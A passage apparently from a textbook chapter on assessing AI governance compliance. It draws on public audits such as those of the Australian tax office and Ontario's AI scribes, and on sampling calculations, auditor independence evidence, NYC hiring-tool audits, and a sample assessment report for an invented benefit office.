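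Signed records can mislead in the same way. The tax office had 33 design documents for 14 recent models, and staff signed checklists stating that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted" before the models went live. The Australian National Audit Office found evidence of approval for only 18. The tax office replied that it finalises these documents on delivery and may record updates elsewhere, so some of the missing approvals may have existed. Still, an assessor who sampled only the checklists would have reported full compliance. It is safer to check each signature against the document it covers.

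Repeating a step is most convincing when the assessor controls the conditions. Ontario, Canada, approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which turn recorded medical consultations into notes. The province's procurement agency sent the suppliers recordings of two simulated consultations. The suppliers produced the notes unsupervised and attested that they hadn't edited them. The Auditor General, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), pointed out that a supplier could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes. A live demonstration would have removed most of that doubt.

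Even under these generous conditions, the medical professionals who evaluated the notes found inaccuracies in those from all 20 approved suppliers. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The agency had collected fairly strong evidence about accuracy, but accuracy counted for only 4% of the marks and had no minimum score, so a supplier could get zero for it and still win approval.

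### How many files to check

At the current rate, first caseworkers at the invented office decide to stop 1,370 payments a year, and each file should show a second check. Suppose 2% of the files, about 27, break the rule. The chance that a random sample contains none of them is:

chance of missing every breach = (1 − b)ⁿ

Here *b* is the share of files that break the rule and *n* is the number of files in the sample. With 25 files, the chance is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. To find the sample size that brings it down to 5%, the assessor solves for *n*:

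n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − b)

For a 2% breach rate this gives 148.3, so she needs 149 files. The same formula, solved for *b*, gives the highest breach rate still plausible at 95% confidence when a sample contains no breaches. That rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of files.

| Files in the sample | Chance of missing every breach if 2% of files break the rule | Highest plausible breach rate after finding none |
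|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 30% | 4.9% |
| 149 | 5% | 2.0% |

An assessor who finds no breaches in 60 files can therefore report that the true rate is probably below 5%, but not that the office always follows the rule. If she finds one breach in 60, the true rate could be nearly 8%. She shouldn't dismiss that breach as a one-off until she knows its cause, because other files may share it. The formula assumes a very large number of files. When there are only 1,370, a sample of 149 misses every breach about 4% of the time, which is slightly better than the formula gives.

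Whether 2% matters depends on how many wrongful stops the missing checks would have prevented. By the office's figures, about 15 of the 27 unchecked stops would be wrongful, and a fresh second review would have caught about seven of those. Seven people losing their income is serious, but the office would help far more people by improving the check, which misses 55% of the wrongful stops it reviews.

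Breaches also tend to cluster. The office stops about 26 payments a week, so a single week in which nobody did the second check would account for nearly the whole 2%. A random sample of 60 would include, on average, only one file from that week. The assessor should also choose some files by risk, such as those from weeks when the usual checker was on leave, from the end of a busy month, or with a second approval seconds after the first.

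An assessor can draw conclusions about all the files from a random sample, but checking high-risk files is better for finding a problem she already suspects. She should report the two results separately, because if 5 of 20 high-risk files break the rule, that doesn't mean 25% of all files do.

Sometimes the assessor doesn't need a sample. If the software records who made each check and when, a simple query can compare the names and times in all 1,370 files. The assessor can then spend her time finding out whether the second person read the claim, which the query can't show.

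### Processes that matter after launch

The second-check rule governs individual decisions. Other procedures determine whether the office notices when the system changes or starts to fail.

| Process | One test | A telling sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance monitoring | Find the last month in which results got worse and ask what anyone did about it | Reports count the flags processed but not the wrong decisions |
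| Model and prompt changes | Compare the live system's version history with the list of approvals | The same person made and approved a change |
| Supplier updates | Take the last three updates and ask for local test results dated before each went live | The supplier's reports are sitting unread |
| Complaints and appeals | Read a random sample of letters logged as general enquiries | The office corrects each successful appeal but never looks for other people with the same problem |
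| Incident handling | Compare the times of each step in recent incidents with the deadlines | Every known incident came from the person who caused it |
| Retirement | Check that nothing still uses a retired model's scores, then reconstruct one of its old decisions | Nobody can name a result that would lead to switching a model off |

**Performance monitoring.** The tax office reported "strike rates" of 97.86% and 99.60% for two of its models that pick out doubtful claims for work expenses. A strike is a closed case in which a reviewer adjusted at least one claim. The tax office said it had recorded baselines before introducing the models, but its regular reports didn't compare the new rates with them, so a reader couldn't tell whether the models had raised the rate from 60% or from 97%. A strike rate also doesn't count the incorrect claims that a model never selected.

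**Model and prompt changes.** A prompt is the written instruction that an organisation gives a general model. Because it is ordinary text, staff may not think of editing it as a software change. At the invented office, someone could shorten the letter-drafting chatbot's prompt and accidentally remove the instruction to mention appeal rights. An assessor who started from the list of approved changes would miss that edit, so she should start from the live system and work back to the approvals. At the tax office, the auditors found cases where staff had reviewed their own changes to a model's code.

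The tax office received regular reports from its cloud provider that said whether the provider's security controls were sufficient and listed any exceptions, but the office didn't review them for two years. At the benefit office, the assessor could ask who read the last report from the fraud model's supplier and what that person did about the known faults it listed.

**Complaints and appeals.** Testing the complaints log would show only how the office treats the complaints it recognises. The invented office logs many letters about stopped payments as general enquiries, so the assessor has to read the enquiries too. If one in ten enquiries is really a complaint, a random sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. She can then trace the complaints she finds to see whether anyone responsible for the model heard about them.

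Incident handling is easy to measure because it has deadlines. The Australian National Audit Office audited privacy at Services Australia, the agency that pays most federal benefits, though the audit wasn't specifically about AI. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

Testing how an organisation learns of incidents is harder. More than 2,000 tax office staff were using approved generative AI tools, and by December 2024 the office knew of six breaches of its policy on them, all reported by the people responsible. A count that relies on self-reporting is probably too low, though six could be the true number. Ontario's network records showed that the only generative AI website it had approved for staff made up about 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites from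 April to August 2025. The figures aren't comparable because the two organisations had different rules, but Ontario's method could detect use that nobody had reported.

**Retirement.** The tax office retired two AI models between July 2023 and May 2024. It had no defined measures for deciding when to retrain or retire a model. It also acknowledged that shutting down old systems can make past results harder to reproduce. The benefit office would face the same difficulty if a claimant appealed after it had replaced the fraud model, so it should keep the old version, or at least its scores and reasons, until the appeal period ends.

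### The Australian tax office audit

The Australian National Audit Office assessed the tax office against three criteria:

1. Does it have effective governance arrangements for adopting AI?
2. Does it have effective arrangements for designing, developing and deploying AI models?
3. Does it effectively monitor, evaluate and report on its adoption of AI?

The ten-person team read records and emails, met staff and outside stakeholders, walked through systems, and considered contributions from the public. The audit cost about A$893,000, far more than most deployers can afford.

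The auditors counted ethics assessments for all 43 of the tax office's own models in production, so sampling error doesn't affect that result. They looked more closely at the 14 models that the office had deployed between July 2023 and mid-May 2024, along with its models for work-related expenses. Looking at every recent model is a good way to learn about current practice, but it doesn't show how staff built the older models. Ten of the 14 also belonged to a single project on tax agents, so the results partly reflect that project's practices.

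Of the 43 models, 32 (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment, but since January 2022 the rule had applied only to new or significantly changed work, so 74% isn't quite a breach rate. Of the 22 models introduced after that date, 12 had no assessment. The tax office considered that two older models had changed significantly, and neither had one. By its own reading, it had therefore broken the rule for 14 of 24 models (58%). The auditors thought this reading too narrow, because the office's guidance counted any update to a model or its data as a significant change. An assessor who reports such a percentage should state which models the rule covered.

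The tax office had people and committees to enforce the rule. It set up a panel in November 2021 to deal with difficult ethical questions about data, but the panel had not met by April 2024. In December 2023 and February 2024, its data ethics team asked the data scientists working on the expenses models about progress on a model ethics assessment and got no reply. The tax office later expected to finish that assessment in early 2025. It completed a separate data ethics assessment of the same models in December 2024, while the audit was under way and more than three years after the project's first model went live.

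Monitoring of the 14 recent models was weaker still. As of June 2024:

- One model had technical performance measures.
- None had evidence that anyone tracked its effect on business outcomes, such as revenue or staff time.
- None had continuing checks for reliability and fairness.
- One had a completed evaluation.

The tax office said it was difficult to develop technical measures for ten of the models because they looked for patterns in data without known right answers. That reasonably explains the lack of an accuracy score, but staff could still have recorded what they found when they followed up on the tax agents a model had flagged. All 14 models had also been in use for less than a year, which is a better reason for not having evaluated them than for not having monitored them.

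The auditors concluded that the tax office's arrangements were "partly effective" on each criterion and overall. In the same conclusion, they found that the office lacked effective arrangements for designing, developing, deploying and monitoring its models. "Partly effective" covers a wide range, so a reader has to look at the detailed findings to judge how serious the problems were.

The audit established that the tax office couldn't demonstrate that its models were fair, but it didn't independently measure how often the models were wrong or whether they treated some groups of taxpayers unfairly. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote in the foreword that the audit office would keep concentrating on governance while it built the skills to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice.

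### Follow-up and later audits

The Australian Taxation Office, in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025), agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations. It had already planned to finish an AI policy by December 2025, and a model register with performance monitoring by December 2026. The auditors listed improvements they noticed during the audit, such as new guidance on reviewing models before deployment, but didn't check whether the office had implemented them properly. No published follow-up appears to have checked this since. Agreeing to a recommendation is no stronger evidence that staff follow procedures than a written policy is, so a returning assessor should repeat the same tests on models deployed since the audit.

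The Queensland Audit Office found a similar gap when it examined two AI systems at the state's transport department for *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The department had set up governance for its cameras that detect phone use and missing seatbelts, but not for QChat, a general AI assistant, or for AI across the department. The cameras' software cut the number of cases needing human review by 98%, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. A test of the human reviewers would therefore cover only the remaining 2%, and an assessor would also have to sample the images the software discarded to find offences it missed.

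In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved AI scribe suppliers had submitted no outside security audit report or certificate. All 20 had declared that they had the necessary documents, and the procurement agency had relied mainly on such declarations. Doctors had guidance telling them to review the AI's notes, but the systems weren't required to make them confirm that they had done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended requiring that confirmation. It would create a useful record, but a doctor could confirm without reading the notes, so an assessor would still need to compare some confirmed notes with the consultations.

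The Ontario ministry responsible for the government's AI strategy reported that it had blocked high-risk AI websites after the audit. The auditors hadn't verified this claim and planned to check it in a follow-up after two years.

The Audit Office of New South Wales reviewed 15 AI projects at ten state agencies for *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). Thirteen had gone through the state's AI assessment, and the other two had started before it existed. That is a much better result than the tax office's, but completing an assessment doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Four of the 15 projects had no cybersecurity risk assessment. The auditors also sampled the evidence behind agencies' ratings of their own cybersecurity, and four agencies couldn't fully support their ratings.

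The New South Wales auditors also counted how many of their findings repeated earlier ones. Across all the internal controls they examined at 26 large agencies, the share of repeat findings rose from 33% to 42% in a year, though most of these controls had nothing to do with AI. The auditors plan a separate performance audit of how the state's agencies use AI.

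## Choosing an assessor and reporting the result

Much of the best evidence on whether organisations follow their own rules comes from public audit offices, but a deployer can't hire one. The invented benefit office has to find its assessor elsewhere, and whoever chooses the assessor can influence the result before the work begins.

### Five kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost |
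|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Fair if it reports to the board, poor if it reports to the manager who bought the system | The widest, all year round | Knows the organisation, may know little about AI | Mostly salaries already in the budget |
| Paid outside auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Can be highly specialised, but quality varies | A fee for each assessment |
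| Certification body | Can't advise the clients it certifies, but they pay it | The management system, within the agreed scope | Has to meet set standards if accredited | Fees for the certificate and for yearly checks |
| Regulator | Strong | Legal powers, where the law grants them | Strong on sector law, often weaker on AI | Staff time |
| Public audit office | Strong | Wide powers over public bodies, usually fewer over their suppliers | Strong on governance, often weaker on testing models | Staff time |

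Internal auditors can visit the complaints desk on any day. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as reporting directly to the board, which should keep it independent of the managers whose work it examines. If the benefit office's internal auditor reports instead to the director who bought the fraud model, she is badly placed to criticise the purchase. Anyone relying on her report should find out who decides her pay and whether she can report to the board without the director's approval.

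In a mixed arrangement, an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues think this exposes less of an AI developer's sensitive information than outsourcing the whole audit, but may raise more doubts about independence. The benefit office has few technical secrets, but it holds claimants' bank details. Its internal auditor could read the files while an outside specialist ran the seeded test.

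Regulators and public audit offices don't depend on the organisation for their income, and they can often demand documents that a paid auditor would have to request. But they choose whom to assess and may not get to a particular organisation for years. A regulator may be able to order changes, whereas an audit office can usually only recommend them.

### When the assessed organisation pays

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if her client chooses and pays her, because she could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Some of the clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from audits of factory pollution.

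Since 1996, the most polluting types of factory in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. For many of them, a private firm visits three times a year, takes readings and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

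Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system. For the other group, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
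- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke. Independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where only 19% of the engineers' readings fell.

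Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reforms changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones. The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

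The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still report false readings if nobody checked them, and checks would have less effect if factories could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring her. The reforms didn't end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

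An AI assessment differs from a pollution audit in ways that could weaken the effect. Two competent assessors may honestly disagree about an office's safety culture, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. Honest reports would probably also have less effect where nobody acts on them. The Gujarat regulator did act on bad results, and about 10% of the factories had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment.

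The benefit office can't set up a central fund for auditors by itself, but it can copy parts of the design. Its board, rather than the director, could choose the assessor and agree a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. A second assessor could repeat a random 20% of the file checks. If the first assessor had checked 60 files and invented the results for 15 of them, a random 12 would include at least one of those 15 about 98% of the time.

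Brundage and colleagues recommend further safeguards for frontier companies, and these safeguards would also suit smaller companies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait a set period before moving between industry and audit jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor.

### Rules for those who certify AI management

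ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard (ISO, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board.

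ISO's January 2025 final draft barred certifiers from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", but let them teach general courses open to the public. It required the audit team to understand both the kind of AI involved and its use, such as fraud detection, though no single member had to know everything. The published wording may differ.

The draft also based the length of an audit partly on how many people were involved in developing or running the client's AI. If the benefit office counted only its two IT staff, it might get a shorter audit that missed the caseworkers, who decide whether to stop payments.

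These rules stop certifiers from judging their own advice, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The nearest equivalent to the engineers' return visits is accreditation, in which a separate body checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial. That body looks at only part of the certifier's work and doesn't normally repeat the audit.

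Accreditation of AI management certifiers is recent. Canada's accreditation body approved its first certifier under the draft standard, then began moving that certifier to the published version, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025). In 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, had seven certifiers close to approval and 12 more in progress. By March 2026, BSI had accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

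Individuals can also get certificates. In August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). The certificate is evidence of an auditor's knowledge, but it doesn't show that she did a particular audit well. The benefit office should check that its supplier's certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier may be accredited only for other standards.

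The EU's AI Act needs a separate group of assessors, notified bodies, which governments designate to check certain high-risk products before sale. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects the designation process to begin in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the Act's duties apply to those devices.

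### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City requires outside audits of some hiring tools but leaves much of the process to the employer. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets an employer use an automated tool to screen candidates or staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. Enforcement began in July 2023.

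The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, and the vendor may supply the data.

The main calculation compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

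In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors make these comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them.

US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In the city's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90.

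The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't show whether high-scoring candidates do the job better, or how recruiters use the scores. A similar audit of the invented benefit office could find that the model flags every group at the same rate, even though 770 people a year wrongly lose payments.

The published audits are often weak even as measures of bias. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a reader often couldn't tell whether an audit included any of the employer's own candidates. Auditors can also use test data if there isn't enough real data, and some generated candidates' scores with a random-number function, so their audits didn't measure how the tools treat real people.

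In 83% of the audits, some candidates' race or sex was unknown. The auditor leaves such people out of the ratios and reports how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter by assuming that all of them belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The city's example includes 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could range from 27% (170 of 640) to 66% (420 of 640). With the white rate unchanged, the impact ratio could range from 0.51 to 1.27.

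These limits are extreme, because the unknown candidates are very unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown candidates have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. That is still too many for an employer to treat a published ratio above 0.8 as proof that its tool is fair.

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

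These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a tool, so they can't tell whether the employer is complying, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Some employers may also have done an audit and withheld it, because a fine of up to $1,500 a day could cost less than a discrimination lawsuit.

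DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how the city enforces its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several.

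According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. It has since agreed to improve how it handles complaints and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

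The regulator had the independence that a paid auditor lacks but still missed most of the problems, so assessors need a thorough method as well as independence. The Comptroller's work also shows the value of having someone review the assessors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a permanent body to do this for frontier AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

### From findings to a grade

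After gathering the evidence, the assessor has to combine very different kinds of findings. A test of the model might produce a percentage, while a review of a contract renewal produces a judgement about what the director should have asked. It helps to rate them all on one severity scale, based on what could happen to claimants. The table does this for the invented office, with illustrative scores from 0 (no concern) to 5 (very serious).

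| Area | Finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| System | 30% of local flags are correct, as the supplier stated | 2 |
| System | Only authorised staff can open claimants' data | 0 |
| People | Every caseworker has completed the training | 0 |
| People | Caseworkers catch 27 of 60 planted wrong flags | 5 |
| Process | The software blocks a stop until 14 days after the letter asking for evidence | 0 |
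| Process | The complaints desk logs complaints as general enquiries | 4 |
| Decision | The director renewed the contract without seeing complaint figures | 3 |

The average is 2.0, which makes the office's problems seem minor. The office could lower the average to about 1.2 without helping any claimants by adding five checks it was sure to pass.

Eticas avoids this by grading on the worst result, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues did with the email-address tests of GPT-4. The three results had severities of 1, 4 and 5, which average 3.3, but the model got an E, the lowest grade. They also add a label (isolated, focal or systemic) to show how widespread the problem is. The GPT-4 problem counts as systemic because two of the three tests have a severity of 3 or more. By the same method, the benefit office would get an E, and its problem is clearly not isolated, since three of its seven findings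 have a severity of 3 or more.

An assessor who doesn't average the results should still let a strong control offset a weak one if it catches the weak one's errors before they harm anyone. If caseworkers caught 90% of the model's wrong flags, their checks would offset much of its inaccuracy. Complete training records would offset none of it, because a claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped loses the same amount whether or not the caseworker has a training certificate.

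When the grade depends on the worst result, each extra check adds another chance that a false alarm will lower it. If an office had no real problems, and each of 20 independent checks had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a serious one, at least one would do so 64% of the time. A thorough assessor would therefore tend to give worse grades than one who ran fewer checks. She can reduce this risk by rechecking the worst result before basing the grade on it. She should also publish the individual findings, because the office can't tell from an E alone what to repair.

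### How much the assessor took on trust

Besides the office's grade, a reader needs to know how far to trust the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier companies. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can comment mainly on a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

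The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody needs that degree of certainty about a benefit office, and it would cost far more than the office could afford.

The office's assessor can still borrow the idea of stating how much she took on trust. She could mark each finding as "told", "shown" or "tested". The supplier told her where its training data came from, the office showed her its rotas, and she tested the caseworkers with planted errors. Marking the findings takes a few minutes and stops a reader from giving the supplier's word the same weight as the caseworkers' test results.

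Brundage and colleagues also recommend letting the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If the benefit office points out that a rota came from a week with a public holiday, the assessor should check and correct it. If the director asks her to change "fails" to "partly meets", she should refuse unless there is new evidence. The board should receive the full report, and the office can publish a version without personal or security-sensitive details.

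### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

Some organisations present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The organisation breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the benefit office, the main claim might be that no more than 20% of stopped payments are wrongful. One of the smaller claims would be that caseworkers catch about nine in ten wrong flags. A safety case lets an assessor see which evidence supports which claim, and what happens to the argument if that evidence is wrong.

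A safety case can also become a search for evidence that a system is safe, carried out by people who already believe it is. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The UK government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

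The Nimrod already had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. QinetiQ approved the work without properly reading the reports.

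Nobody had properly assessed the danger of a fire around the duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand.

The benefit office could make the same mistake even if all its evidence were true. Its safety case might cite the completed training, the rule that a caseworker reviews every flag, and the trial before launch, in which caseworkers cleared 27 of 30 wrong flags. A year later, caseworkers catch only 45% of wrong flags, but the people writing the case would have no reason to test again.

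One remedy is to write beside each claim what would make it false, and to ask someone with no stake in the answer to look for it. For the claim about caseworkers, this could be staff turnover or a growing backlog, and the seeded test would show whether either had undermined the claim. The first page of the case should also list every open hazard for the person approving it.

### A sample report

The office, dates and figures in this one-page example are invented.

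**Fraud-risk model at the housing-benefit office: assessment report, 4 December 2026**

The assessment covers how the office bought, uses and oversees version 3.2 of the model at its current threshold. It does not cover the letter-drafting chatbot or the supplier's development work. Fieldwork ran from 7 September to 27 November 2026.

**Independence.** The board chose the assessor and agreed the fee in advance. The assessor has no other business with the office or the supplier.

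**Evidence.** The assessor planted 60 wrong flags in caseworkers' normal work and rechecked a random sample of 200 flags and 100 stopped payments. The assessor also read rotas, complaints and contract records, and interviewed 14 staff separately.

**Conclusion.** The office exceeded the agreed limit of 20% wrongful stops. Of the 100 stopped payments rechecked, 56 were wrongful. The overall grade is E, based on the most serious finding.

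| Finding | Basis | Repair | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of stopped payments are wrongful | Tested | Recheck the past year's 1,370 stops, starting with payments still stopped, and repay claimants | Director | Start 7 December 2026, finish 26 February 2027 |
| Caseworkers catch 45% of wrong flags and have 12 minutes for each flag instead of 30 | Tested | Review only 16 flags a week, and leave the other claims in payment, until the rota provides 20 hours | Team manager | 7 December 2026 |
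| Caseworkers need a manager's signature to clear a flag | Tested | Let qualified caseworkers clear flags alone | Team manager | 18 December 2026 |
| The director renewed the contract without complaint figures, because the complaints desk logs complaints as general enquiries | Shown | Count complaints about stopped payments and report them monthly to the director and the board | Head of complaints | 15 January 2027 |
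| Neither the office nor the supplier checks the model's accuracy on local claims | Told by both | Name a person on each side in the contract | Director | 29 January 2027 |

The assessor has high confidence that the office exceeds the limit, because the seeded test and the recheck of stopped payments agree. The true share of wrongful stops is probably between 46% and 66%. The assessor can't say whether the model treats some groups worse than others, because the supplier hasn't provided the data.

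This conclusion lapses on 30 November 2027. It lapses sooner if anyone changes the model version or the threshold, if caseworkers receive more than 50 flags in a normal week, or if more than a quarter of the caseworkers leave.

As a follow-up, the assessor will repeat the seeded test and check 100 new stopped payments by 28 May 2027. If 30 or more were wrongly stopped, the director will suspend the model. If 21 to 29 were, the assessor will check another 200 before the board decides.

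The office corrected two dates in the draft. The director considers the finding about the contract renewal too harsh. The assessor reviewed that objection and left the finding unchanged.

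## Whether these assessments make AI systems safer

An assessment makes people safer only if the assessor finds a real problem, somebody fixes it, and the fix reduces harm. The invented benefit office could accept every finding in the assessor's report and still stop as many valid payments as before if it added review time to the rota but staff never got that time.

The combined effect is roughly a product:

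reduction in harm = share of harm whose causes the assessor finds × share of those causes the office acts on × how well the fixes work

Suppose the assessor finds the causes of 80% of the wrongful stops, the office acts on half of those findings, and its fixes prevent half of the stops they target. Wrongful stops then fall by 20%, from 770 a year to 616. Finding every cause would raise the reduction only to 25%, whereas acting on every finding would raise it to 40%.

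| Effect | Evidence it needs | At the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Finding problems | A check of what the assessor found and what she missed | A second assessor examines the same files without seeing the first report |
| Getting them fixed | A return visit that repeats the original tests | Caseworkers face new planted errors six months later |
| Reducing harm | A comparison with similar organisations that had no assessment | Wrongful stops fall further than at comparable offices |

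### Evidence from AI

Assessors do find problems, such as the missing ethics assessments at the Australian tax office. It is much less clear how many they miss, because few organisations pay for a second team to check.

Some of the clearest evidence that companies fix problems that outsiders find comes from audits of face-analysis software. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three companies' products. The products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the tests later that year. The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, while two companies outside the first audit had error rates above 20% for the same group. Those two may have started further behind, so the comparison is only suggestive. The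 audit also tested products rather than organisations, and a more accurate face analyser isn't necessarily less harmful if shops use it to profile more customers.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits outside investigations with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, and the recall or redesign of algorithms already in use. These are the successes, though, and investigations that everyone ignored are harder to find.

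Changing how a whole organisation manages AI seems to take longer. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in New York City's agencies. The Comptroller's staff had examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the child-welfare agency, covering January 2019 to November 2022. They recommended adopting a unified AI framework, identifying gaps in policy, and putting policies in place to close them. A follow-up report of 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented each recommendation, according to Smart Cities Dive.

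By April 2026, New York City had defined its terms, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun developing a risk-assessment process. But it still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

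The city replied that its latest annual report, in March, listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The record number could reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate tools and create a complaints process, was due by June. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

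Agencies did better in the Comptroller's October follow-ups on other subjects. According to the figures in *State audit follow-ups show preschool and dam safety fixes still incomplete* (2026), they had fully implemented 16 of 21 recommendations and partly implemented the other five. The state's technology office had completed all eight recommendations on tracking computer hardware within about 20 months. Tracking hardware is easier than writing AI rules for dozens of agencies, so this doesn't establish that officials take AI findings less seriously, but three years is a long time to go without a full AI inventory.

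None of this evidence measures harm. The New York follow-up tracks what the city did about recommendations, and the public audits in Australia, the Netherlands and Ontario didn't compare how many people came to harm before and after. Accredited certificates for AI management date only from about 2025, so there has been little time for long-term studies of certified organisations. Researchers in other fields have studied how assessments affect harm for much longer.

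### Workplace inspections

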